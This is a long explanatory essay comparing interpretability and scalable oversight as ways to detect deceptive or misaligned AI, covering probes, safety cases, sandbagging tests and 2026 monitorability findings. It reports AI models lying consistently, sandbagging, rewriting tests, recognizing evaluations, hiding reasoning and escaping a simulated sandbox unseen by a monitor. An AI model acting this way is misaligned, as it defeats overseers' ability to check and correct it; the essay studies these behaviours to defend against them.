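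An overseer can counter flattery by having a second system argue against the user's belief. This helped people in an experiment by Carro and colleagues, but the weakest AI model used as a judge abandoned correct answers.

Reward hacking is the failure that both approaches are best placed to catch. If a program rewrites its own tests, a reviewer can see that in the code. Goodfire compares AI agents to amoral students with a mostly absent teacher. Oversight provides the missing supervision, but developers have to pay for a review of every task. A probe costs almost nothing to run on every task, though it may miss a kind of cheating that its training examples didn't include.

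### Two models that behave alike

Scalable oversight provides a standard for judging a model's work, but it cannot distinguish between two models that behave alike, because even a perfect reviewer would have to give identical work the same grade.

Few models may be able to lie consistently enough to withstand questioning. Leike told Filan that a model is an ineffective liar if it lies only some of the time, or says "yes" when asked whether it lied. He found the idea of a system that lies so consistently that no interrogation exposes a contradiction frightening, but thought this was "not that easy" to do. He proposed measuring the difficulty by training a model to pursue a harmless secret aim, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and seeing how much help it needed to keep the secret.

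Overseers can also make consistent lying harder without looking inside the model. They can put the same question to many copies that can't coordinate their answers, or edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't being tested. They can also set up honeypots, which are situations where the model seems able to misbehave without being caught. All of these methods depend on the model making a mistake.

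Interpretability has a clear advantage in principle. If two networks have the same design but would behave differently in some situation, their weights must differ, even if nobody has ever put them in that situation. But most current tools read activations, which show only what a model is computing at the moment, so a model that isn't planning anything during the test may have nothing suspicious in its activations.

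Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, compared a deceptive model that hasn't planned a betrayal to a factory cleaning robot. The robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle because it has never been in one. The model might likewise behave well because it has worked out that pleasing whoever is in charge usually benefits it, without having planned what it would do if nobody were in charge. Researchers would then find no thought of betrayal in its reasoning, even though it was deceiving them.

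### Facts that aren't in the network

When Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the harm depended on an open internet connection. Without it, the same commands would have been a harmless exercise. Interpretability might have shown whether the models believed their targets were real, but not whether they were right, because the connection was part of the test environment, not the models.

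Unlike interpretability, oversight can bring in outside facts, but only if somebody collects them. Anthropic's offline monitor accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. An overseer could have checked that claim by testing the connection, which doesn't require any AI.

Part of an agent's plan can also be outside the network. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) gives the example of a system that does whatever a recipe book says. A complete explanation of the network would reveal that it follows recipes, but not what it is going to cook. In a real case, the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, so an investigator who read only one agent's activations would have missed much of the plan.

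Both methods would miss some harms. A model might sincerely recommend an economic policy that experts approve and that turns out badly ten years later. Researchers would find no deception in the model's activations, and reviewers would find no flaw in its recommendation.

### Is interpretability necessary?

In 2023 Leike told Filan that interpretability was "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for alignment. He said it wasn't necessary because there was a good chance that researchers could solve alignment "purely behaviorally". This is partly reasonable, since whether training produces a safe model doesn't depend on anyone looking inside it, and patients already trust surgeons without anyone reading their brains.

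But a surgeon can't tell which of her operations count. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its record is weaker evidence, and people need some other reason to trust it. Leike made a similar point later in the interview. His biggest worry was that nobody would know how aligned AI systems were, rather than that they wouldn't be aligned enough. He imagined a company with a system that was probably fine, but a few experts would still be worried, each week of delay would be very expensive, and further tests would remain inconclusive. More tests are unlikely to settle the question if the model might recognize them.

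Researchers who design alignment schemes have also tended to assume they will have interpretability tools. In 2020 Hubinger surveyed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, including debate and recursive reward modeling, and all 11 relied on such tools at some point. This shows that the designers wanted interpretability, but it doesn't prove that nothing else would work.

Leike's claim is therefore stronger for making a safe model than for establishing that a model is safe. If behavioral tests can't distinguish the honest model from the consistent liar, the obvious alternative is evidence from inside the model. Whether people need that evidence depends on how close real models come to being consistent liars, which is what Leike wanted to measure.

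### Is it sufficient?

Leike based the other half of his claim on having no good explanation of how interpretability, even if somebody solved it, would align a superintelligence. The dosing software shows one gap in such an explanation. Segerie points out another gap, that understanding a dangerous thing doesn't make it safe. Physicists know exactly how atomic bombs work, for example. He also asks whether anyone who could read Voldemort's mind would feel safe in the same room as him.

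The best reply is an idea called retargeting the search, which would use interpretability to align a network fairly directly. If the network stores its goal in an identifiable place, researchers could find that goal and replace it with a better one without understanding the rest of the network. Segerie, who is skeptical of most uses of interpretability, calls this a promising quest.

Using interpretability to find a model's goal and replace it might not work, because networks may not keep their goals in one place. Even if it did work, somebody would still have to decide what the new goal should be and check that the model pursued it well. Scalable oversight is meant to make that check possible for difficult work, so Leike seems to be right that interpretability isn't sufficient.

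Scalable oversight isn't sufficient for alignment either, because a model that lies consistently can get past it. But it has a better claim than interpretability to being necessary, at least as long as people want AI systems to do work they can't judge alone. On tasks with no answer key, people need some way to tell good work from bad, and knowledge of a network's internals, however detailed, doesn't provide one.

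### Segerie's case against interpretability

Segerie had taught interpretability before he wrote his essay. He is most confident in his criticism of enumerative safety, the idea that researchers could list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones.

On one view, searching a model for dangerous features can't work because features aren't dangerous individually. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a system that tries to shoot people or to one that detects weapons at an airport. The properties that matter, such as skill at hacking or awareness of being in a test, are made of many ordinary parts. Situational awareness probably includes knowing the date, the model's location and what its user needs, and a model without that knowledge would be much less useful. A system could also deceive people even if none of its parts were deceptive on their own.

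Anthropic's later auditing game fits this criticism. An auditor who read the sparse autoencoder's list of features would have found the model's tendency to favor chocolate, but not the hidden objective behind it.

Segerie also predicted that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have used ordinary prompting and not interpretability alone. The 2026 investigations mostly support this, since both METR and Anthropic relied mainly on black-box evidence. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a partial exception, though Nanda notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the method that worked there was simple.

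Richard Ngo replied in the comments on the essay that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo considered interpretability the most promising way to reach a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and thought that was reason enough to pursue it. He also argued that understanding what happens inside models is the way to build the safe-by-design models Segerie wanted.

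Another participant thought Ngo was conflating two kinds of understanding. Learning how superconductors work might help a manufacturer produce more of them, but a good theory may take decades to find and still not show how to make them more cheaply. Engineers often make progress by trial and error. Some facts about a network's internals are crucial to safety, but many more are irrelevant.

Segerie had quoted Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability. In a more damaging reply, Hubinger agreed that it was hard but said he thought the alternatives were even harder. He was particularly skeptical of relying on a model's written reasoning, because a model doesn't have to write down its deception in a form people can recognize.

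Segerie expected the first models with human-level abilities to plan in English, because he didn't think a network could work out how to take over the world in a single pass through its layers. Reading the plan would then be far easier than probing activations. He put the chance that these models would plan in English at about 60%, while the researcher who proposed the hypothesis put it at 20%. He wanted developers and governments to make it more likely.

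He later wrote that some claims in the essay were no longer correct and that he had become more optimistic about interpretability. His main reasons were sparse autoencoders and methods, such as steering, that work directly with a model's representations. DeepMind's negative results weaken the first reason, while the work on Sonnet 4.5 supports the second.

### Nanda's case against relying on it

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. He had once believed the common argument that only interpretability can reliably show whether an AI system is honest, because a deceptive system can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computations should be much harder.

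Nanda came to think that the argument holds the two approaches to different standards. It is right that black-box methods are unreliable, since models can often tell when somebody is testing them. But it assumes that interpretability has no problems as serious. He listed several:

- The tools make errors and leave things out, and the missing part could be the one that matters.
- Nobody knows what is really happening inside a large model, so researchers can't measure how close their explanations come.
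- Alongside some tidy structure, models seem to have a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits.
- Examining a whole model would take a great deal of AI labor, which can introduce its own mistakes.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

His most important objection is that interpretability can't easily prove a negative. Finding signs of deception is informative, but a researcher who finds none may have missed them, and it isn't clear whether she would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to be confident that it isn't deceptive.

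Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is deceptive, and her test flags 60% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. A flag raises the chance to about 11%, which is enough to justify an investigation. A clean result lowers it only to about 0.4%. To lower it to 0.001%, the test would have to catch about 99.9% of deceptive models, and nobody has enough naturally deceptive models to measure a detection rate that high.

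Some of Nanda's readers suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. In principle this works, and it would be a form of alignment by interpretability alone. But one participant doubted that existing explanations covered more than half of the tiny pieces of a network that researchers were trying to explain. Another worried that many individually understandable parts could still combine into something incomprehensible.

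A theoretical result also supports Nanda's view. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. A language model is a different kind of network, and training would have to produce the backdoor without anyone designing it. But the proof shows that complete access to a network doesn't always make hidden behavior detectable.

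Nanda still expects interpretability to add useful evidence, especially for systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent, and to help explain strange behavior when it appears. He doubts that any current method, black-box or white-box, will be highly reliable against a superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He makes an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, which he doesn't feel able to predict. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

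Of the easy ways to monitor early systems, Nanda would probably have started with reading their written reasoning. He knew this reasoning could be misleading, but he thought a model working at the limit of its ability would probably need to write down its intermediate steps, much as a person needs paper for long division. The most dangerous plans should be difficult, so they should leave a written trace.

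One reply to Nanda warned that the models most in need of control might reason in a form that people can't read. By the end of 2026, researchers had measurements relevant to this concern.

### Written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published *Loss of Oversight*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how monitorability might change. In December, the institute published results from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

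The most important result for Nanda's argument is how much a model can do without writing anything down. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out their working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before got beyond about six minutes.

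Models may still need written reasoning for hard tasks, but the threshold for "hard" has risen. A plan that takes a capable person half an hour to think through might once have left a written trace, and now it might not. However, the times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a competition problem differs from planning to deceive a company, which would probably involve many steps over several days, with new information arriving along the way.

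Anthropic and OpenAI have both seen their newer models become harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey works on white-box tools, so this conclusion suits his team, but OpenAI had no such reason to report it about its own model.

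The institute also asked models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often a model would hide something without being asked.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model that the institute calls DERWENT, without naming its developer.

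The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try. The institute tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the model still refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. 凤凰网 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

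Models are also noticing more often when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic reported about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, though the tests were too different to compare directly.

At a rate of 96%, a model would consider the possibility that someone is checking its alignment in about 960 of 1,000 test scenarios. Only the other 40 or so would show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. That makes a good score less informative, though the figure isn't evidence of deception. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

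### What this means for white-box methods

These results make white-box methods more valuable if they work, but they are not evidence that the methods work. When GPT-6 Astra solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything, it must compute the intermediate steps in its activations. A tool that could read those steps would recover what the written reasoning no longer shows. Henry similarly argues that a behavioral test fails on a model that behaves differently when people are watching, but a method that reads what the model is computing doesn't obviously fail.

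Reading activations during a test also has limits, because the activations may be affected by the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can detect that suspicion with natural language autoencoders, even when the model doesn't mention it, and can try to suppress it by steering. But they still have to infer how the model would behave if it had never suspected a test.

Longer silent reasoning may also be harder to decode. Attribution graphs often fail to give satisfying insight into how a model handles even short prompts, and a computation that does the work a student would need 40 minutes for is likely to be much more complex.

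White-box methods depend on black-box evidence. Researchers need examples of deception to train a probe to detect it, and they often find those examples by reading what models wrote. They also compared natural language autoencoders' descriptions with the text the model was processing, and found that some details were invented. If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will have fewer examples to learn from and less text to check their tools against.

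The institute's mathematics problems could provide a better test. A competition problem usually has only a few sensible routes to the answer, so researchers know roughly which intermediate results a model should reach. They could give the model a problem, forbid it to write out its working, and check whether a white-box tool recovers those results. A tool that failed would be a poor choice for finding unwritten plans. Even if it succeeded, researchers would still need to test it on motives, for which nobody has a list of the correct intermediate steps.

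## How can the two be combined?

Researchers already combine the two approaches when they check white-box tools against what models write, but developers can combine them more deliberately. They can train a model with scalable oversight and then test it with interpretability, or show an overseer what happened inside the model. They can also have AI systems do the interpretability work, or use evidence from both approaches in one argument that a model is safe.

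### Training with one and testing with the other

Leike told Wiblin that he divides alignment methods into training methods, which make a system more aligned, and validation methods, which show people how confident they should be that the training worked. Researchers make the same division in ordinary machine learning when they hold back some examples for a final test. As Leike put it, "You don't want to train on the test." If those examples leak into the training data, the model can pass without having learned anything general.

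Scalable oversight suits training because it produces grades, and interpretability suits validation because it can provide evidence that doesn't come from the grader. Independent evidence matters when the grader has a weakness. For example, the model that Kenton and colleagues trained on a weak judge's verdicts would have passed a final assessment by the same judge, because it had learned what that judge would accept.

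*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from advanced AI. DeepMind would monitor a model during training but might not use the monitor as a training signal, because doing so could lead the model to hide bad behavior rather than stop it.

A developer who keeps interpretability for the final test has to decide what to do when a model fails. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of conversations with Olah, suggests discarding the model and training another. Olah expected this to help with ordinary failures, such as a model that has learned a poor substitute for the intended goal, as long as the model isn't trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

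How much a second attempt helps depends on how often the training process produces deceptive models. Suppose nine in ten models are deceptive, and the test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes will end up with a deceptive model 79% of the time. If only one model in a hundred is deceptive, the figure is about 0.4%.

Developers usually look for the cause of a failure and fix it. Anthropic did this when it removed the data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests. This passes some information from the test back into training, so it is a mild form of leakage. Such a fix is easier to defend when researchers understand the cause. For example, a tool led researchers to untranslated answers in Claude Opus 4.6's training data. Finding those answers gave them a reason, independent of the tool, to expect the fix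 to work.

### Feedback on how a model reached its answer

Some researchers would use interpretability during training despite the risk, because rejecting bad models in a final test doesn't produce a good one. Olah and his coauthors made this argument in an article about tools for visualizing networks, pointing out that human feedback may not correct a problem that rarely shows up in the answers people grade.

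Suppose a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays has learned to recognize the portable scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. Its answers at that hospital are mostly right, so it gets good grades, and nothing in the training pushes it to use the lungs instead. Olah and his coauthors proposed showing people how a network makes its decisions and letting them grade that too. A doctor who saw the network relying on the edge of the picture, where the scanner leaves its mark, could then give it a lower grade even when the diagnosis was correct.

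*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares giving feedback on a model's process with asking students to show their work. It adds that such feedback could steer training away from models that nobody can read, whereas a developer who leaves interpretability until the end may find her finished model unreadable.

Olah and his coauthors acknowledged that a model might learn to look right in the interface and fool the people using it. A more cautious option is model diffing, in which researchers compare versions of a model to see what changed. An overseer could use it to follow a model's development without rewarding the model for what she sees. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons before and after additional training is a recent example.

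Developers already give feedback on a different kind of process, the steps a model writes down. Leike told Filan that at OpenAI, people graded each step of a mathematical solution, and a reward model learned from those grades. This was much more effective than grading only the final answer, though he was unsure whether it would stay competitive in the long run. He didn't think a loss of capability would matter much for an AI system that does alignment research, because it only has to be useful to its developers, not compete in a market.

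The steps a model writes can differ from what it computed. One model wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it had used a different method. A grader who saw only that description would have approved it.

### Two classifiers that give the same answers

Overseers usually try to get a good model and a bad one to produce different outputs, then decide which output is better. Debate and critiques help with that decision. Sam Marks, first author of the 2025 study of hidden objectives, has worked on the case where the outputs never differ in any way the overseer can judge. The overseer then has to compare how the models reach their answers, which Marks called cognition-based oversight.

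He made the problem precise by using classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ behave identically on a set of inputs A if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in A

One of them works as intended and the other doesn't. The overseer has inputs from A and can read both classifiers' activations, but she has no labeled example on which the classifiers disagree. She has to work out which will be more accurate on a wider set of inputs. (In an easier version, she also sees inputs on which they disagree, but nobody tells her the right answers.)

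Marks and his colleagues tried this with short biographies. They wanted a classifier that could tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women.

| Biography | In the training data? | Answer based on profession | Answer based on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | Yes | Professor | Professor |
| Female nurse | Yes | Nurse | Nurse |
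| Female professor | No | Professor | Nurse |
| Male nurse | No | Nurse | Professor |

A classifier that used profession and one that used gender would both get full marks on the training data. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession 62% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. The overseer in Marks's problem would not have the balanced set, so the researchers looked for the fault without it:

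1. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on various parts of the model.
2. They estimated which features had the most effect on the classifier's answers to the original biographies, and kept the top 67.
3. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more likely. They judged that 55 of the 67 features concerned gender.
4. They switched off those 55 features.

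The classifier then got the profession right 89% of the time. When the researchers retrained its final step on the same one-sided biographies, with the gender features still off, its accuracy rose to 93%. A classifier trained on balanced data did no better.

The original classifier was essentially an ordinary probe, the tool that beat SAEs in DeepMind's tests. It failed here because the labels fitted gender and profession equally well. SAEs helped because a person could read the features and decide which were relevant to profession. The experiment also used internals to improve a classifier without rewarding it for how its internals looked.

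One reader suspected that the researchers had benefited from information the overseer wasn't supposed to have, because they had built and labeled the features using a wide range of text, which presumably included some female professors. Marks doubted that this mattered, since someone who saw only the original biographies would still notice a feature that responded to "she" and "her". That person couldn't strictly rule out that the feature responded to female pronouns only when they referred to nurses, but Marks thought that would be a strange thing to believe.

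### Where the method should fail

Pronouns are easy to recognize, but Marks expected the method to fail completely on the harder problem of distinguishing a classifier that reports whether a statement is true from one that reports whether smart people would believe it. The two classifiers agree on every statement people can check. Suppose the overseer finds a feature that is active for "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." She must decide whether it represents truth or what smart people believe, but both kinds of feature would be active on the same examples among those she can judge. Interpreting the feature is therefore as hard for her as telling the classifiers apart.

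Marks hoped that researchers could learn to understand features by their roles in circuits instead of by the texts that activate them. For example, a feature that represents how clever the questioner is would be alarming if the classifier used it to choose its answer, but less so if the classifier used it only to choose its wording.

Marks was more hopeful about cases where the bad classifier has to use information that the good one can ignore. Suppose a classifier should report whether a diamond is still in a vault, but instead reports whether the security cameras will show it there. The two answers are the same until somebody tampers with the cameras. But the bad classifier's answer depends on the cameras even when nobody has tampered with them, so an overseer only has to find out whether the answer depends on them. Marks said that if interpretability tools couldn't detect this, he would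 worry about their usefulness elsewhere.

Another researcher objected to Marks calling this scalable oversight, because the term usually covers judging particular actions, not predicting how a model would behave on inputs nobody has considered. Marks accepted that his usage was unusual. But he had noticed that many people treated scalable oversight and deceptive alignment as separate problems and assumed that interpretability applied only to the second. They were surprised when he said he wanted to use it for oversight.

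Marks spent most of his time on the threat of reward hacking that pleases the grader, where some outputs are bad and people fail to notice. Knowledge of a model's internals could help an ordinary reviewer catch them. Leike raised with Wiblin the question of whether researchers could tell which bugs a model knows about. If they could, a reviewer with 40,000 lines of code to read could start with those bugs and test the program to confirm or dismiss each one. Her final judgment would still depend on the code, so a misleading signal from the activations would mostly waste her time. It would do more harm if she skipped the rest of the code because nothing there was flagged.

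AI auditors have started to work in a similar way. For example, Anthropic gave its auditing agents natural language autoencoders to help them find a hidden objective.

### AI systems as interpretability researchers

The amount of material is a problem for human interpretability researchers too. A person who spent one minute on each of GPT-2's roughly 300,000 neurons would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain these neurons. It explained few of them well, but the experiment's lasting contribution was a procedure that didn't need a person for each neuron. Leike told Wiblin that once such a method works across a whole network, a company can use more computing power to run it on its biggest model.

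According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah thought a complete explanation of a network was possible but might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Better image networks had clearer concepts than worse ones, and he expected this trend to continue until models were about as capable as people. After that, he expected their concepts to remain clear but become alien and harder for people to follow.

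That account tentatively attributes this last decline to the limits of human readers. With AI help, an overseer might continue to understand networks whose concepts no unaided person could follow. Scalable oversight would then partly determine how far interpretability can go. However, an AI system that grasped an alien concept would still have to explain it to a person, who would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

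In July, *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) set out a more ambitious plan for the research organization Transluce. Steinhardt wants to build an assistant that can answer questions such as "Does the model have an objective it wouldn't admit to if asked directly?" The assistant would turn the question into a test, find cases that meet the test's conditions, and let a person check them by running the test's code.

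Transluce would first train the assistant on many experiments on one model, the subject. Each experiment is a short program that does something to the subject, such as changing its prompt, retraining it or steering its activations, and then measures the result. To get enough variety, Transluce plans to generate these programs from published research papers. After this training, the assistant would practice on oversight tasks with checkable answers, and finally learn to respond to questions in ordinary language.

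Steinhardt's example is a test for sandbagging, when a model hides what it can do. The program takes a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems, and does the following:

1. One language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
2. The subject does each task twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without it.
3. Another language model rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
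4. The program subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it, and reports whether the gap is more than 1.5 points.

During training, the assistant sees some of a program's outputs and predicts the others. For example, it might see the kind of task and predict whether there is a gap. It might also be told that there is a gap and propose a kind of task that would produce it, which amounts to searching for sandbagging. Steinhardt's central hypothesis is that people can express any well-defined oversight question in this form.

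He argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running a program always shows its output. This is an advantage over human feedback training, in which a rater's false belief becomes part of the reward. It also lets Transluce produce data without paying people to label it. The plan is to build a larger assistant at each stage, much like the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to check each time whether the work is on track. But developers replace their models often, and an assistant trained on one model would presumably need new experiments for the next.

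### Who checks the explanations?

The sandbagging test compares a model's replies with and without a label, so it works only if the model is less suspicious of being tested when the label is absent. If a model as alert to tests as Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected one in both cases, it could sandbag on every task. The program would then correctly report no gap, but that result would not show whether the model was sandbagging.

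The test can also find sandbagging where there is none. Suppose an honest subject's ratings vary randomly from reply to reply, with a standard deviation of two points. With 20 replies of each kind, the gap would exceed 1.5 points by chance about nine times in 1,000. An assistant that tried 1,000 kinds of task would make about nine false discoveries. Repeating the test with new tasks would eliminate almost all of them, if someone thought to do it.

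The person who checks the code in Transluce's approach therefore has the same job as a reviewer in scalable oversight. In the sandbagging example, the premise that checking is easier than doing seems to hold, because the program is only a few lines long and she can see what it compares. A test for a hidden objective would probably be longer and rest on more assumptions, and she could easily miss a false one.

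Explanations of individual neurons raise the same problem, even if researchers score them on how well they predict the neuron's activity, as OpenAI did. Suppose a neuron responds to Canada in 999 of every 1,000 texts that activate it, and to the trigger for a backdoor in the other one. The explanation "This neuron responds to Canada" would get the same near-perfect score whether the AI system that wrote it had overlooked the trigger or concealed it.

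A second AI system could act as the opposing debater by searching for text on which the explanation fails. Its claims can be tested more reliably than those in most debates. If it claims that some phrase about a password also activates the neuron, anyone can run the network on the phrase to check. But it still has to find the phrase, which could be very difficult if a trigger is rare.

Explanations of motives are harder to settle. When a natural language autoencoder describes a model as trying to mislead a grader, a critic can propose other explanations, but there may be no single input that would show which is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' editing test can show that a description contains something the model uses, but not that the whole description is true.

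### One argument that a model is safe

Developers also have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and no single method can establish this. Shah and colleagues briefly outline how the parts of DeepMind's plan could contribute to a safety case, which they define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

Their plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, using scalable oversight, which they call amplified oversight, to judge its work. They also want to establish which tasks need oversight for the model to behave well everywhere. The second is meant to hold even if the training fails. Developers treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

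Shah and colleagues list interpretability among the "enablers" that can strengthen the plan's other measures, not as a third line of defense. But their definition of misalignment suggests how much they may need it. They count an AI system as misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. One example is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong. If it didn't know, they would call the harm a mistake, which they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent. The same wrong answer could belong to either category, so telling which may require evidence of what the system represented.

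The plan covers systems that match or exceed 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. It assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly without a matching jump in computing power or research effort, which would let developers find flaws in their methods while the stakes are lower. That makes it more modest than OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan.

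Pfau has sketched a safety case based on debate, with the main claim that a model is safe to use on a certain range of problems. Theory can help show that the rules of debate reward honesty. To check that training has produced an honest model, Pfau suggests searching for inputs that are close to normal ones but would make the model behave badly. Pfau thinks an efficient search probably needs white-box tools.

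Pfau sees this as a compromise between relying on tests alone, which can't cover every situation, and proving that a model will never write unsafe code whatever input it receives, which seems too hard. Dividing the argument into parts also lets different teams work on them at the same time. Pfau expects most of the parts to remain useful if researchers replace debate with another oversight method.

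Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a full argument of this kind about models the company had already trained. One of its claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior in general and that nobody has discovered. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims:

- Experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
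- Experience with training processes that people designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the particular training processes used for these models produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

None of the four supports "very unlikely" by itself. Together they can, provided that they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason.

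### When two checks fail together

A calculation shows how much that condition matters. Suppose that 1% of models are deceptive and that a developer has two checks, such as an audit by an AI overseer and a probe that reads activations. Each check catches 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 hypothetical models.

| Models remaining | Deceptive | Honest | Share that are deceptive |
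|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| After passing one check | 400 | 94,050 | 0.42% |
| After passing both, if their errors are independent | 160 | 89,348 | 0.18% |
| After passing both, if their errors coincide | 400 | 94,050 | 0.42% |

If the errors are independent, the probe catches 60% of the deceptive models that got past the audit. If the errors coincide, it catches none of them. Real checks would probably fall between these two cases. If the probe caught only a quarter of the deceptive models that passed the audit, the final share would be about 0.33%.

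More checks help a lot if they are independent. Each pass multiplies the odds that a model is deceptive by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. After eight passes, the chance of deception falls from 1% to just under 0.001%. But about a third of honest models would fail at least one of the eight checks, and nobody has eight checks known to fail independently.

Checks can fail together even when they use very different methods. A deceptive model that recognizes a test and behaves well during it could get past both the audit and the probe. Checks can also fail together when one is used to develop the other. A probe trained on examples that an AI auditor found, for instance, may miss what the auditor misses. For a similar reason, Shah and colleagues want the people who attack a system's safeguards against misuse to work separately from those who build them.

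Developers could measure how often interpretability and oversight checks miss the same deceptive models by deliberately training such models and running both checks on them. If each check missed 40 out of 100 models, about 16 would escape both checks if the errors were independent, and 40 would if the errors coincided. The result might not apply to models that became deceptive without anyone intending it, but it would still be better than assuming independence.

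In March, outside reviewers at METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. They mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how much the alignment assessment could detect, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. They also noted minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

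METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful partly because it doesn't come from a test. But it covers only the situations that users happened to create, and developers don't have such a record when deciding whether to release a new model.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on behalf of METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

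Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An argument that depends mainly on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the alignment training and safeguards stay just as good.

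## Where should research effort go?

Developers will need stronger evidence from oversight and interpretability once limited capabilities no longer keep a model's risk low. How to divide research effort between the two depends partly on how much of a model people need to understand. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed their approach to that question since 2025.

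### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately bet that within 5 to 10 years the field would have an "MRI for AI", a checkup likely to show whether a model tends to lie or seek power, how attackers could trick it, and what it is good and bad at. Developers would scan a model, try to fix any problems, and scan it again.

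Amodei didn't think behavior alone could settle whether a model is deceptive. He compared questioning a model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer might be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He also complained that without evidence from inside models, people had only theoretical arguments about deception, which some found completely convincing and others laughable.

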